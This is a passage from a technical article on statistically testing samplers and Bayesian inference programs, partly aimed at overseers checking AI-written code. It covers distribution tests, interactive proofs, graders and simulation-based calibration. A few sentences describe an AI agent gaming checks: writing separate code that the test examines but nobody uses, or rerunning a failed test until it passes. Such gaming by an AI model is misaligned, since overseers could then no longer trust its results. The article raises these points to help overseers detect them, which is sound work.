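| Binomial | 4, altered | 0 | 50 | 6.0–20.1 million |
| Binomial | 5, altered | 0 | 50 | 6.0–20.1 million |
| Binomial | 6, altered | 0 | 50 | 6.0–20.1 million |
| Poisson | 1, correct | 50 | 0 | 0.81–1.05 million |
| Poisson | 2, altered | 0 | 50 | 0.83–1.08 million |
| Poisson | 3, altered | 0 | 50 | 0.84–1.08 million |
| Poisson | 4, altered | 0 | 50 | 0.14–7.7 million |
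| Poisson | 5, "harmless" change | 49 | 1 | 0.81–1.05 million |
| Poisson | 6, "harmless" change | 50 | 0 | 0.80–1.05 million |

The single rejection of the correct binomial sampler is unsurprising, because the settings allowed a 10% chance of error. On binomial samplers, Lachesis was on average over 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe, an earlier tester.

The labels in this experiment may not all be correct. Version 5 of the Poisson sampler shifts the centre of the proposed values by 10. The program returns most proposals through a shortcut that never compares them with the target, so the output shifts too. At a mean of 1,000, where the standard deviation is only 32, the rejection looks justified. At a mean of 3,020, the average output is still several units too high. A test of the mean would detect this with a few thousand ordinary draws, but Lachesis accepted the program after 863,000 calls.

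The printed Poisson code also seems to contain an accidental error. Every version, including the one labelled correct, uses log (k − 1)! where the formula has log k!. Lachesis accepted the "correct" version at every setting, but if the programs in the experiment shared this error, about 1% of that version's draws would lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, instead of about 0.006%.

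Such errors can pass because Lachesis was set to guarantee rejection only at a total variation distance of 0.5 or more. A normal sampler whose variance is 2% too large has a distance of about 0.005. Stricter settings require many more calls, since the bound on their number grows as 1/(η − ε)⁴. Lowering η from 0.5 to 0.05, with ε still at 0.01, multiplies the bound by about 22,500. For a subtle error in a familiar distribution, an ordinary test of the mean or variance needs far fewer calls.

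### When AI-written code can offer this access

In the published version of their paper, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) assume full access to the code and the freedom to change it, which an overseer of AI-written code usually has. The program must also have a convenient place to impose the restriction, such as a formula applied to one random number or an input that lists the allowed outcomes.

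Many programs have no such place. Forcing an epidemic simulator to end with exactly 40 or 41 cases would take a different algorithm, which could have errors of its own. The tester could run the original program until it returns one of the two chosen outcomes, but with a million equally likely outcomes, each conditional draw takes 500,000 runs, which eliminates the savings.

An overseer could tell an agent to give every sampler optional lower and upper limits from the start. But the agent might write separate code for restricted draws, and the test would then examine code that nobody uses. A quick check is to set the limits to the whole range and use the same seed as an unrestricted run. If both runs use the same code, their outputs should be identical. The agent also has to derive the limits on U from the formula in the program, because limits from a textbook formula would be wrong whenever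 the program's formula is wrong.

### Claims from an untrusted helper

Chiesa and Gur (2017) asked in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* how much a helper could reduce a tester's work. The helper, or *prover*, knows the whole distribution but may lie. The tester, or *verifier*, sees only draws from the distribution and the prover's messages. In a valid protocol, the verifier must, with high probability, accept a true claim if the prover is honest and reject a claim that is far from true whatever the prover does.

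In the simplest protocol, the prover sends a list of all k probabilities. The verifier checks the claim against the list, then uses about √k/ε² draws to check the list against the sampler. This saves draws if testing the claim directly would take more draws than checking the list.

A prover's help does not reduce the number of draws needed to check that all k outcomes are equally likely. An honest prover would always send the same list, so the verifier could write it without help. Chiesa and Gur proved that checking this claim still takes on the order of √k draws, and a similar argument shows that a longer conversation would not help either. An agent that wrote a shuffle therefore cannot use such a protocol to greatly reduce the number of draws needed to confirm that the shuffle is fair.

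Proving that a sampler is *wrong* can take much less work. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) describes a guessing game for this. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover a draw from the sampler, and on tails it sends a draw from the target distribution. The prover has to guess where the draw came from.

If the two distributions are identical, the draw carries no information about the coin, and every strategy is right half the time. If they differ by a total variation distance of d, the best strategy is to answer "sampler" whenever the outcome is more likely under the sampler than under the target, which is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. A prover who reliably wins more than half the rounds has therefore shown that the sampler is wrong, even if the verifier doesn't trust the prover or understand the strategy.

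For the sampler with a million outcomes and a distance of 0.1, the prover can win 55% of rounds. Distinguishing this from guessing takes about 1,300 rounds, with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, and only half of those rounds use a draw from the sampler. The number of rounds needed does not depend on the number of outcomes. If the prover can state its rule briefly, such as "even-numbered outcomes are too common", the verifier can skip the game and count even numbers in 367 fresh draws.

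The coin and the sampler's seed must both stay secret. A prover who knew the seed could recognise the sampler's draws and win even when the program is correct. Secrecy matters in other protocols too. Chiesa and Gur proved that if the verifier reveals all its random choices as it makes them, the number of draws multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least roughly the number of draws needed without help.

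### Obstacles to using these protocols on real code

Later protocols deal with harder claims. Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that, with a prover's help, about √k draws are enough to estimate the number of possible outcomes, the entropy or the distance from uniformity. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) notes that each of these takes almost k draws without help. Accepting a sampler that is only approximately right would therefore take fewer draws, but for a program that returns 100 random bits, √k is still about 10¹⁵.

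*Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) combines a prover with conditional draws from pairs of outcomes. The prover states roughly how likely each outcome in a sample is, and the verifier uses the draws to check the ratios between these probabilities. Ratios alone are not enough, because a prover could scale every probability by the same factor. For example, every pair in a uniform distribution is split evenly, whether there are a thousand possible outcomes or a million. The verifier must therefore also establish the actual probability of some outcomes. The number of draws in the full protocol grows only as a power of log k, but the two sides still exchange about √k outcomes.

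These protocols assume a prover who knows the program's actual output distribution. An agent that wrote a sampler knows what it meant the program to do, but the program may do something else. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that computing the exact distribution of a randomised program is #P-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected. The protocol in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) protects the verifier only against provers without enough computing power to break a standard cryptographic function, but the prover still has to obtain the information behind its claims. If an agent can reason exactly about its code, it may do better to write a formal proof that a computer can check.

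The guessing game is easier to use because the prover does not need to know everything. Any rule that wins clearly more than half the time is evidence of an error, even if a second AI system found the rule by studying the code or a large set of earlier draws. If the prover fails to win, that shows very little, since the sampler may be correct or the prover may have missed an error.

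## Comparing draws with a known distribution

Most programs offer neither conditional draws nor a helper, so the usual test compares ordinary draws with whatever the tester knows about the target distribution. The choice of test depends on whether the tester has the probability of every outcome, a formula for the cumulative distribution, a trusted program, or a density with an unknown constant.

### Known probabilities

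If the tester knows the probability of each outcome, the simplest check compares observed counts with expected ones. Suppose someone runs the faulty three-card shuffle 1,200 times. A fair shuffle would produce each order about 200 times.

| Order | Observed (O) | Expected (E) | (O − E)²/E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123 | 171 | 200 | 4.205 |
| 132 | 229 | 200 | 4.205 |
| 213 | 218 | 200 | 1.620 |
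| 231 | 227 | 200 | 3.645 |
| 312 | 183 | 200 | 1.445 |
| 321 | 172 | 200 | 3.920 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 | 19.040 |

The total of the last column is the *chi-square statistic*, χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E. Dividing by E adjusts for larger counts varying more by chance. With six outcomes, a correct sampler's total averages about 5 and exceeds 15.1 only 1% of the time. A total of 19.0 has a p-value of about 0.002, so the test rejects the shuffle.

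The *likelihood-ratio statistic*, G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E), measures how much better the observed frequencies fit the draws than the stated probabilities do. Here it is 19.1. The two statistics usually agree when all the expected counts are large.

With 1,200 draws and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chi-square test catches this faulty shuffle roughly 70% of the time. A tester who already knew which three orders to count would catch it 90% of the time.

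Both p-values rely on an approximation that is inaccurate when expected counts are small. Suppose a table includes 20 rare outcomes, each with an expected count of 0.01. A correct sampler will return at least one of them in 18% of tests, and a single appearance adds 98 to χ². Merging the rare outcomes into one category avoids such false alarms but also hides any error in how probability is divided among them.

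A better fix is to simulate the null distribution. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, did this for code they had written with help from AI tools. The code adds a hidden statistical mark to DNA written by a language model. At each step it has to draw one of 4,096 six-letter tokens from a deliberately altered distribution. The test took 5,000 draws at each of 256 points in the generated sequences, so the expected count per token averaged only 1.2 at each point. If all tokens were equally likely, G would average about 4,750 for a correct sampler, while the usual approximation predicts 4,095, give or take 90, so a test that relied on the approximation would fail nearly every correct sampler.

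For each of the 256 tests, Provatas and colleagues therefore simulated 999 further samples of 5,000 draws from the target and calculated G for each. To get the p-value, they counted the simulated values at least as large as the observed one, added one, and divided by 1,000. This p-value is valid however small the expected counts are, but it can never fall below 0.001. The simplest correction for running 256 tests would require a p-value below 0.0002, so they used a less strict one.

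Chance alone should produce about 13 p-values below 0.05 in 256 tests. The marking sampler produced 13 with one language model and 5 with another, and the ordinary sampler produced 12 and 14. The test could also detect a wrong program, since it rejected all 16 samples when Provatas and colleagues compared ordinary draws with the altered distribution.

The simulated samples and the draws under test came from the same computed probabilities, so this test could not detect a mistake in computing them. Provatas and colleagues checked that computation separately against a public reference implementation and a slower version of their own.

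### Known distribution functions

For continuous outputs, a tester can use the largest gap between cumulative distributions, as described earlier. Its usual name is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|, where F is the correct distribution function and Fₙ is the one calculated from n draws. The *Anderson–Darling statistic* combines the gaps at all values:

A² = n ∫ (Fₙ(x) − F(x))² / [F(x)(1 − F(x))] dF(x).

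The denominator is small in the tails, where chance produces only small gaps, so a gap of a given size counts for more there than in the middle. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works best on errors that move a lot of probability across one point near the middle, such as a shift of the whole distribution. The Anderson–Darling test is usually better at finding a wrong spread or wrong tails.

Suppose a standard normal sampler never returns a value above 3 or below −3. The largest gap between its cumulative distribution function and the correct one is only 0.00135, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 1.5 million draws to detect it reliably at a 1% false-alarm rate. The Anderson–Darling test needs several times fewer. A tester who counts the draws outside −3 to 3 needs only 1,700.

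Neither test accounts for how far an extreme draw lies from the rest. If the target distribution hardly ever exceeds 150, a draw of 200 and a draw of two million affect both statistics almost equally.

The target distribution must also be fixed in advance. Merz and Shirts (2018), in *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations*, warn that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is invalid if the tester estimates the distribution's parameters from the same draws. For example, if a sampler's variance is 2% too large, a test that compares its draws with a normal curve fitted to their own mean and variance cannot detect the error. This mistake is easy to make in code, and an overseer should look for it in any test an agent has written.

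### A trusted second sampler

Sometimes the tester has no formula, only an older program that is known to be right. Both statistics have two-sample versions that compare two sets of draws. Because both sets vary by chance, the test needs about twice as many draws from each program as it would need for a known target. A very large stored sample from the trusted program removes most of the need for extra draws from the new one. The comparison cannot detect an error that both programs share, which is a danger if one AI agent wrote both from the same misreading of the specification.

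Other tests suit outputs with many components, such as images or long lists of parameters. *Maximum mean discrepancy* starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two outputs are. With X and X′ drawn from one program and Y and Y′ from the other, its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where E denotes an average. If the programs sample the same distribution, outputs from different programs are as similar on average as outputs from the same program, and the result is zero. To find the p-value, the tester shuffles the labels that say which program produced each draw and recalculates the statistic many times.

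The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A common kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between x and y grows, at a rate set by a length scale. If the scale is far too short, almost every pair has a similarity near 0 and the test has little power to detect a difference. If it is far too long, the statistic depends almost entirely on the difference in means, so the test misses a wrong variance.

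In a *classifier test*, the tester trains a program to tell the two samplers' draws apart, then measures its accuracy on draws held back from training. This is the guessing game from the previous section, with a trained classifier as the prover. It can find complicated differences that nobody thought to look for, but small differences barely change its accuracy. If a normal sampler's variance is 2% too large, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.24% of the time. Confirming that this is better than chance takes more than half a million held-back draws, while a direct test of the variance needs 74,000.

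### Grading student programs

Kim and colleagues built an automatic grader called StochasticGrade, which compares a student's program with a correct solution. It works as follows:

1. Draw 500,000 values from the solution and store them.
2. Draw 400 values from the student's program and compare the two sets with a two-sample test. With an overall false-alarm limit of 1%, this first test uses a limit of 1/64 of 1%.
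3. If the program passes, add draws until the sample is four times as large, double the limit and test again.
4. Accept the program if it also passes the sixth test, which uses 409,600 draws and a limit of half of 1%.

The chance of failing at least one test is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even when the tests share draws. The six limits add up to less than 1%, so later tests can reuse the earlier draws.

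Kim and colleagues tried the grader on 2,169 programs from four assignments in an introductory course at Stanford, which a teaching assistant had labelled by hand. This table gives the share of incorrect programs that it caught on three of them, with the limit set at 1%:

| Assignment | Difference in means | Difference in means and variances | Anderson–Darling | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
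| Exponential waiting time | 83.5% | 81.8% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Circle sizes, capped at 150 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 51.5% | 98.6% |
| Ten random integers | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability further takes more work. On these assignments, the grader failed between 0.2% and 1.4% of correct programs, and the rate sometimes went slightly above the limit when the grader had to estimate a threshold by simulation.

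No single statistic was best in every case. Many students' exponential samplers returned values that were slightly too high. A shift of 0.001 moves the mean by 0.3% of a standard deviation, and only the Anderson–Darling statistic detected it, after about 300,000 draws on average. This is probably because an exponential distribution starts abruptly at its lowest value, so a shift leaves a gap there, in the tail that this statistic weights heavily.

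The circle assignment reversed the ranking. Only about 0.03% of values should exceed the cap of 150 and be thrown away, but a program that omits the cap occasionally returns an enormous circle. The Anderson–Darling statistic missed this error because it uses only the ranks of the draws, while the statistics that use their sizes detected it. One student had returned a Poisson count instead of an exponential time. The comparison of means missed that error because the two distributions have the same mean, despite their very different shapes.

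For the lists of ten integers, the grader reduced each list to one randomly chosen summary number, such as its distance from a random point. One planted error copied a value from one randomly chosen position in the list to another. Most of the statistics detected this error when computed from distances, but not when computed from a weighted sum of the ten values.

Obvious errors often showed up in the first 400 draws, 1,024 times fewer than a single test at the full sample size would use. The single test was about equally accurate. Testing can stop early only for wrong programs, though, because a correct one has to go through all 409,600 draws. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be impractical for slow simulators.

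### A density known up to a constant

For most Bayesian posteriors, the tester can calculate the density only up to an unknown constant factor and has no trusted draws. The next section describes several checks for this situation. One test uses only the *score*, s(x) = d ln p(x)/dx, the slope of the log density. The unknown factor doesn't affect the score, because multiplying p by a constant only adds a constant to ln p.

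If the draws come from p, then for any smooth function f that does not grow too quickly, the average of s(x)f(x) + f′(x) is zero. For the standard normal distribution, s(x) = −x, so choosing f(x) = x gives 1 − x², whose average is zero only if the draws have a mean square of 1. For the sampler whose variance is 1.02, the average is −0.02.

A *kernel Stein discrepancy* considers a whole family of functions f at once and takes the largest average. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) derives a formula that makes this search unnecessary. For a single variable, the squared discrepancy is the average over pairs of independent draws x and y of

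u(x, y) = s(x)s(y)k(x, y) + s(x) ∂k/∂y + s(y) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂y,

where k is again a kernel. The tester estimates the null distribution by giving the draws random weights and recalculating the average many times.

When the target has separate humps, the test can easily miss errors in how much probability each hump has. The slope of the log density within one hump hardly depends on the probability in the others. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, compared two mixtures of the same two bell curves, one weighted 50/50 and the other 40/60. Half the average squared difference between the mixtures' slopes was about one billionth. The slopes differ noticeably only in the valley between the humps, where there are almost no draws.

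Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, measured how this affects a test. With two humps six standard deviations apart, 1,000 draws and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejected about 5% of the time whatever the weights were, no more often than it would for correct draws, even if one hump was missing entirely. Counting the draws in each hump would expose the fault, but only if the tester knew the correct weights, which are hard to calculate for a density with many variables. Detection also depends on the kernel. In *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022), one type of kernel detected undersampled humps that a more common type missed.

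Liu and colleagues propose moving the draws before testing them. Each draw may jump towards another hump under a Metropolis–Hastings rule. Draws from the correct distribution still follow it after the jumps, so the false-alarm rate stays the same. If the weights were wrong, the jumps change the shape of the humps, which the test can detect. The jump must be slightly longer or shorter than the distance between the humps, because a jump of exactly that distance would lay one hump on top of the other and hide the error again. In the two-hump example, this method raised the test's power to almost 100% when the weights were clearly wrong.

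The method first has to find the distribution's peaks. In a harder problem, estimating sensor positions from noisy distances, one badly tuned sampler clearly missed some of the peaks. The ordinary test rejected none of ten samples, while one version of the new test rejected eight and another rejected none.

### Simulators with known means and variances

A stochastic simulator's full output distribution is often unknown, but for simple models someone can calculate the mean and variance. Evans, Gillespie and colleagues, in *The SBML Test Suite*, supply 39 models of randomly reacting molecules with known answers, in a standard file format for biology. The user runs the simulator n times and, at each time point t, compares the average count X̄ and the variance S² with the correct mean μ and variance σ²:

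Z = √n (X̄ − μ)/σ and Y = √(n/2) (S²/σ² − 1).

For a correct simulator, Z is roughly a standard normal draw, and so is Y if the counts follow a bell curve. The usual limits are ±3 for Z and ±5 for Y. Because each model has many time points, a correct simulator will occasionally exceed a limit. SBML's *Basics principles of running a test* treats one to three violations as probably fine, unless the same ones recur when the user repeats the test.

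The suite recommends at least 1,000 runs, more reasonably 10,000, and up to a million for subtle errors, because the same error produces a larger Y with more runs. If the variance is 2% too large, Y averages 1.4 with 10,000 runs and 4.5 with 100,000, so the simulator usually passes. With a million runs, Y averages about 14 and the simulator fails.

Correct code can also fall outside these limits. *FERN*, a simulation package, failed the test on one model, in which the number of molecules drops back whenever it passes a threshold. Its developers suggest that such resets make the results vary more than the limits allow.

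A simulator can also pass while behaving incorrectly. Suppose it drew the number of molecules at each time point independently, with the correct mean and variance. Every Z and Y would look right, but the number would jump between time points in ways the reactions do not permit. To catch this, the tester would have to compare a quantity that links two times, such as the correlation between the molecule counts at those times.

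### Molecular simulations

Physicists rarely know the energy distribution of a simulated liquid, but they do know how it should change with temperature. At a fixed temperature T, each state of the system has a probability proportional to exp(−βE), where E is its energy and β = 1/(k_B T), with k_B a physical constant. The probability of observing energy E also depends on Ω(E), the number of states with that energy, which nobody can calculate for a realistic system. Shirts (2012), in *Simple quantitative tests to validate sampling from thermodynamic ensembles*, eliminates it by running the simulation at two temperatures and dividing one distribution by the other:

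ln [P(E | β₂)/P(E | β₁)] = constant − (β₂ − β₁)E.

This is a straight line when plotted against E, and the user's two temperatures determine its slope. The tester fits the line and counts how many standard errors separate its slope from the correct one. Shirts added errors averaging about 0.06% of the energy to a simple artificial system, with 500,000 draws at each temperature. The errors were practically invisible on a plot but shifted the slope by five to seven standard errors.

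If the two temperatures are too close, the slope is nearly zero, and if they are too far apart, the energies hardly overlap. As a rule of thumb, the centres of the two energy distributions should be about as far apart as the sum of their standard deviations.

Shirts used the test on thermostats, the algorithms that hold a simulation at its intended temperature, and most of them passed. The Berendsen thermostat, already known to produce too narrow a spread of energies, gave a slope for kinetic energy that was about seven times too steep, 68 standard errors from the correct value. Merz and Shirts later found the same fault in simulated water. The average kinetic energy was correct for the intended 300 K, so a check of the average temperature would have missed the fault, but the spread was correct for about 220 K.

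In other cases the average is the better check. When Shirts cut off the forces between particles at too short a distance, the average temperature was 23 standard errors off and the slope for total energy was only two standard errors off. When he made the time step too long, however, the slope for kinetic energy was 13 standard errors off and the average temperature was less than two.

The test cannot show whether a simulation has visited all the states it should. Ω(E) cancels from the ratio whatever its value, so the slope can be correct even if both runs are stuck in the same small group of states. Shirts therefore describes the test as necessary but not sufficient.

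Since 2018, every major release of GROMACS, a widely used molecular simulation program, has had to pass tests of this kind. Merz and Shirts also recommend testing parts of a system separately, because some thermostats keep the total kinetic energy correct but give too much of it to some kinds of motion and too little to others.

### What a pass means

A pass means that the tester detected no difference in the chosen statistic for the inputs tried. The size of error this rules out depends on the number of draws and tests. In the DNA example, if the 4,096 tokens were equally likely, 5,000 draws would reliably reveal an evenly spread error only if it made half the tokens at least 26% too likely and the other half at least 26% too unlikely. An error of 10% at every point would be hard to find in any one test, but across all 256 tests it would produce about 35 p-values below 0.05 instead of 13.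 An error at a few points could still go undetected, and Provatas and colleagues say that their results do not prove the sampler correct at every possible state.

In Kim and colleagues' fourth assignment, the program chooses between two options based on past rewards, so they had to decide which reward histories to use as test inputs. They used a randomly chosen history and caught 98.7% of the incorrect programs. Beginners' mistakes probably affect most histories, but this test could still miss an error that occurs only in a rare special case.

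A pass is also weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts, as when developers rerun a failed test. Kim and colleagues warn of the same problem with students who resubmit a wrong program. An AI agent can make dozens of attempts in minutes, so the overseer should record every attempt or hold back a final test that the agent cannot run.

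## Checking a sampler against its own model

A tester usually has no trusted draws from the posterior to compare with the program's. The tester can get some by simulating data from the Bayesian model, which also produces exact posterior draws.

### One exact draw per simulated dataset

Suppose a simulation draws a coin from the bag in which one coin in ten has heads on both sides, tosses it three times, and repeats this a million times. About 212,500 runs give three heads, and about 100,000 of those used a two-headed coin. That is 47%, the posterior probability calculated earlier with Bayes' formula. The coins behind the runs with three heads are therefore exact draws from the posterior for that result.

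For any model, drawing a parameter θ from the prior and then data y from the model produces each pair (θ, y) with probability p(θ) p(y | θ). This equals p(y) p(θ | y), so the pairs have the same distribution as if y had been drawn first and θ had then been drawn from the posterior. The value of θ that generated a dataset is therefore one exact draw from the posterior for that dataset.

Realistic datasets practically never repeat, so the tester gets only one exact draw for each. Programmers often simulate a single dataset from a known value and check whether the program recovers it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) warn in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that this check reveals very little. A correct program's 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, while a faulty program whose intervals are ten times too wide almost never misses.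 A useful test has to combine many simulated datasets.

### Geweke's joint-distribution test

Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, compared two ways of producing pairs of parameters and data:

1. Draw θ from the prior and y from the model given θ. Repeat from scratch each time to get independent pairs.
2. Start a second series with one more such pair. Update θ with the MCMC sampler under test, using the current y, then replace y with new data drawn from the model given the new θ. Repeat both updates many times and record each pair.
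3. Choose some quantities, such as θ, θ² or the average of the data, and calculate the mean of each in both series.
4. For each quantity, calculate z = (ḡ₁ − ḡ₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²), where ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ are the two means and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors.

If the sampler is correct, both updates in the second series preserve the joint distribution of parameters and data, and z is roughly a standard normal draw. A large z means something is wrong. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

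Generating new data at every step amplifies small errors, such as Grosse and Duvenaud's typo of 0.51 for 0.5. When the typo makes the estimated variance within clusters 2% too large, the next dataset's variance is also 2% too large, and the sampler then adds another 2%. In their experiment, the variance soon exploded.

A simplified version of the model shows how the error grows. Suppose there is one cluster with a known centre, each dataset has 100 values, and the prior for the variance is an inverse gamma distribution with shape 5, scale 4 and therefore mean 1. If the variance currently averages m, a correct sampler's next average is (4 + 50m)/54, which stays at 1. With the typo, it is (4 + 51m)/54. The average rises from 1 to 1.019, then to 1.036, and eventually levels off at 1.33, where the prior offsets the error. The tester therefore has to detect an error of 33% instead of 2%. With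 1,000 values per dataset, the prior is too weak to offset the error, and the average grows without limit.

Grosse and Duvenaud suggest using fewer data points when the results are too noisy to interpret. Smaller datasets tie the parameters less tightly to the data, so the chain mixes faster, but they also weaken the amplification. With only 20 values per dataset, the error levels off at about 5%.

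*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) describes Geweke's test as the gold standard for MCMC algorithms, with the drawback that it gives no indication of where an error is. Grosse and Duvenaud therefore recommend checking each conditional distribution in the sampler first, without random draws. For any two values x and x′ of one unknown, and any values z of everything else, the formulas must satisfy

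p(x′ | z)/p(x | z) = p(x′, z)/p(x, z).

A wrong formula will almost certainly break this equality at randomly chosen values, and the tester can check the equality to ten decimal places. With the typo in place, only the check on the faulty function failed. Grosse and Duvenaud caught most of their own mistakes with checks like this.

A sampler can still be wrong when its formulas are correct. *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (Gruber, Kastner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a sampler, published in 2015 for a popular model that shrinks small effects towards zero. Its steps were in the wrong order. To draw d and e together given f, a program can draw e from p(e | f) and then d from p(d | e, f). If it draws d first, it uses the old value of e instead of the new one. Gruber and colleagues ran a version of Geweke's test with 250,000 iterations of each simulator.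 The two distributions disagreed for almost every quantity they tried, and agreed after they corrected the order.

Measuring the sampler's performance would not have reliably revealed this error. In one setting, correcting the order reduced the average squared error from 42.5 to 16.4, but with a different prior it increased the error from 12.5 to 14.0. On a benchmark that used only the second prior, the incorrect sampler would have scored better.

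### From quantiles to ranks

Geweke's test needs access to the sampler's individual steps. In 2006, Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed a test that treats the program as a black box. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates a dataset, runs the program on it, and calculates the fraction of the program's draws that fall below the true value. Over many datasets, this fraction should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Cook and colleagues summarised the results by converting each fraction to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve and applying a chi-square test.

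This works for exact quantiles but not for a finite number of draws. With 100 independent draws, the fraction can take only 101 values, including 0 and 1, which correspond to minus and plus infinity on the bell curve. A correct program produces a 0 or a 1 about 2% of the time, so in a test with 100 datasets it has an 86% chance of an infinite score. Draws from a Markov chain also resemble each other, which distorts the fractions further. A 2018 blog post by one of Talts's co-authors, *better check yo self wreck yo self*, reports that the group got bad results even on models that they knew worked.

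*Simulation-based calibration* (SBC), the method that Talts and colleagues developed in response, uses ranks:

1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Run the program on the dataset to get L posterior draws. If they come from a Markov chain, run it for longer and keep only every tenth draw, say, so that the L draws are nearly independent.
3. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
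4. Repeat for many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, the true value and the L draws all come independently from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the L + 1 ranks. This holds exactly for any L.

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 datasets, takes 999 draws for each, and sorts the 1,000 possible ranks into five equal groups. The following table gives the expected count in each group when the true posterior is a bell curve:

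| Program's posterior | 0–199 | 200–399 | 400–599 | 600–799 | 800–999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 20% too narrow | 250 | 169 | 161 | 169 | 250 |
| 25% too wide | 146 | 229 | 249 | 229 | 146 |
| Too high by 0.3 standard deviations | 294 | 225 | 191 | 163 | 127 |

When the posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls above or below most of the draws, and the histogram has a ∪ shape. When it is too wide, the true value tends to fall in the middle, and the histogram has a ∩ shape. When the draws are too high, the true value gets too many low ranks, and the histogram slopes down to the right. For a correct program, each count is between about 167 and 233 in 99% of tests, so all three errors would show up clearly. With only 100 datasets, the expected counts for the narrow posterior would be 25, 17, 16, 17 and 25, and a correct program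 could easily produce those counts by chance.

Tall spikes at the lowest and highest ranks usually mean that the draws are correlated. They cluster together, so the true value often lies above or below all of them. The sampler itself may be correct, so the remedy is to keep fewer draws from a longer chain.

The histogram's shape shows how the posterior is wrong but not which piece of code caused the error. In one experiment, Talts and colleagues generated true values with a standard deviation of 10 and fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1. The histogram had the ∪ shape of a posterior that is too narrow, although the computation was correct.

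A histogram also may not show small errors. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximate method, on a model that maps HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 datasets, every bar of the rank histogram was within the range expected by chance, but a plot of the cumulative distribution of the same ranks showed slightly too many low ranks.

Automating these checks can produce false alarms in at least two ways. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026), which tested a neural network's posteriors for six parameters, explains both. With 50 draws per dataset, the 90% interval covers 45 of the 51 possible ranks, so a perfect program has 88.2% coverage, which looks too low. And if a correct program is tested separately on each of six parameters, at least one p-value is below 0.05 about 26% of the time.

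### Choosing what to rank

A program passes simulation-based calibration (SBC) even if a bug makes it ignore its data and return draws from the prior. The true value in SBC is also a draw from the prior, so its rank among the program's draws is uniform.

Many researchers took this to be a basic limit of SBC. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem comes from ranking only the parameters. A *test quantity* is the number the tester ranks, calculated from the parameters and possibly the data. The paper recommends adding the likelihood p(y | θ) as a test quantity, which measures how well a parameter value fits the simulated data. The tester calculates it for the true value and for each of the program's draws, then ranks the results.

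A true value tends to fit its own data better than an unrelated draw from the prior. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior, and the data are a single observation equal to θ plus standard normal noise. A draw from the correct posterior fits the data better than the true value exactly half the time, but a draw from the prior does so only about 30% of the time. If a faulty program samples from the prior instead of the posterior, the true value's likelihood therefore ranks too high among those of the program's draws, and around 20 datasets are usually enough to show it.

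Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and, in most cases, three data points:

| Planted error | Ranks of the two parameters | Ranks of the likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns the prior | Pass | Fail after a handful of datasets |
| Ignores one of three data points | Pass | Fail reliably after about 20 datasets |
| Ignores one of 20 data points | Pass | Show only a small discrepancy after 1,000 datasets |
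| Omits the correlation between the two means | Pass | Fail before any other quantity |
| Adds a small random bias to each posterior | Fail eventually | Fail noticeably sooner |

Ignoring one of 20 data points barely changes the posterior, so the error is hard to detect from the likelihood of all the data. It was detected relatively quickly from the likelihood of the ignored point alone. A tester would not know which point the program ignores, but indexing mistakes often drop the first or last item in a list, so ranking the likelihoods of those two points separately is an easy precaution.

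SBC is commonly run on each parameter separately, which can miss an error in how the parameters vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) ran SBC on 999 simulated datasets, found uniform ranks for each parameter, and noted that this result could not rule out such an error. Ranking the product or difference of two parameters, or the likelihood, would test for it.

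Other quantities can be more sensitive than the likelihood. Modrák and colleagues also describe a Stan forum discussion about how to sample a list of proportions in increasing order that add up to one. Changing variables in a probability density requires a correction factor, and one proposed version had an exponent one too small. The results were only slightly biased, so an informal check would probably have missed the error. SBC detected it fastest through the smallest proportion and the prior density, and much more slowly through the likelihood. The error was in the code for the prior, which the likelihood does not include. The program passed SBC after the exponent was corrected.

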